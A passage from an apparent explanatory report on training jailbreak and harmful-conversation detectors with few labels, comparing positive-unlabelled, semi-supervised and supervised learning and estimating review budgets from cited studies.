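The company's data would be much harder to use this way. About 17% of the prompts in the study were jailbreaks, and 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates. With a recall of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about 0.5% of the prompts that the detector labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless. With the same recall and false positive rate but a prior of 0.001, about half of the company's new positives would be harmless. The company would also begin with no labelled safe conversations, while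 Piet and colleagues had a month of data with both classes labelled.

Semi-supervised learning uses the classifier's guesses more cautiously. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) started with equal numbers of labelled harmful and safe prompts. Their methods use a guess only if the classifier is confident in it, and then train the classifier to give the same answer for a reworded version of the prompt. The table gives F1 scores for the best of three methods when a language model did the rewording, on test prompts from the same collection as the training data.

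| Labelled prompts | Labelled data only | With about 75,000 unlabelled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| 2,000 | 0.828 | 0.856 |
| All 77,013 | 0.870 | – |

Unlabelled prompts helped, but training on 2,000 labels alone worked better than training on 200 labels plus all the unlabelled data. The gains were also less reliable on prompts from other sources. On a test set from OpenAI, the best method in the table raised F1 from 0.531 to 0.589 with 200 labels but lowered it from 0.659 to 0.585 with 2,000. Dinută and colleagues suggest that the unlabelled data, which came from the same source as the labelled data, may not have been varied enough. If the company has time for 2,000 well-chosen reviews, it should do them before it tries to supplement 200 labels with unlabelled data.

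### When a few confirmed safe cases are enough

Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compare upper bounds on the error of the two kinds of training. The bound is lower for PU learning when

π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√n₋

where n₊, nᵤ and n₋ are the numbers of confirmed positives, unlabelled cases and confirmed negatives. With 200 confirmed positives, a million unlabelled conversations and a prior of 0.001, supervised training has the better bound only with more than about 870,000 confirmed safe conversations, because the pool is already almost entirely safe.

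The answer is very different for a queue of suspicious cases. In Yan and colleagues' four test settings, about half of the alarms were false and the pools were small. "Positive" means safe there, so the confirmed negatives are genuine alarms. By the same formula, 8 to 32 genuine alarms would be enough to favour supervised training. Staff could find that many by reading at most about 60 random alarms, and would also confirm some false ones. The formula assumes that the known positives are a fair sample, which the 40 accepted runs are not, so the case for reading some alarms is probably stronger than the formula suggests. Yan and colleagues did not compare their method with a classifier trained on a few dozen reviewed alarms, the alternative most teams would have.

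The company's flagged conversations are similar. Suppose 160 of its 200 confirmed cases score above the threshold, and 40% of the 2,000 newly flagged conversations are harmful. The formula then favours supervised training once staff have confirmed that about 120 flagged conversations are safe, which takes about 200 reviews. The split budget in the first table includes 400 reviews of flagged conversations, which would give about 240 safe verdicts and 160 harmful ones.

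These bounds are only a rough guide to actual errors, but they suggest using two classifiers for different jobs. The company can use a PU classifier to pick 2,000 conversations out of a million, and an ordinary supervised classifier, trained on the reviewers' verdicts, to rank them. The second classifier learns nothing about harm that the first one fails to flag, so the company still has to read random conversations from below the first one's threshold.
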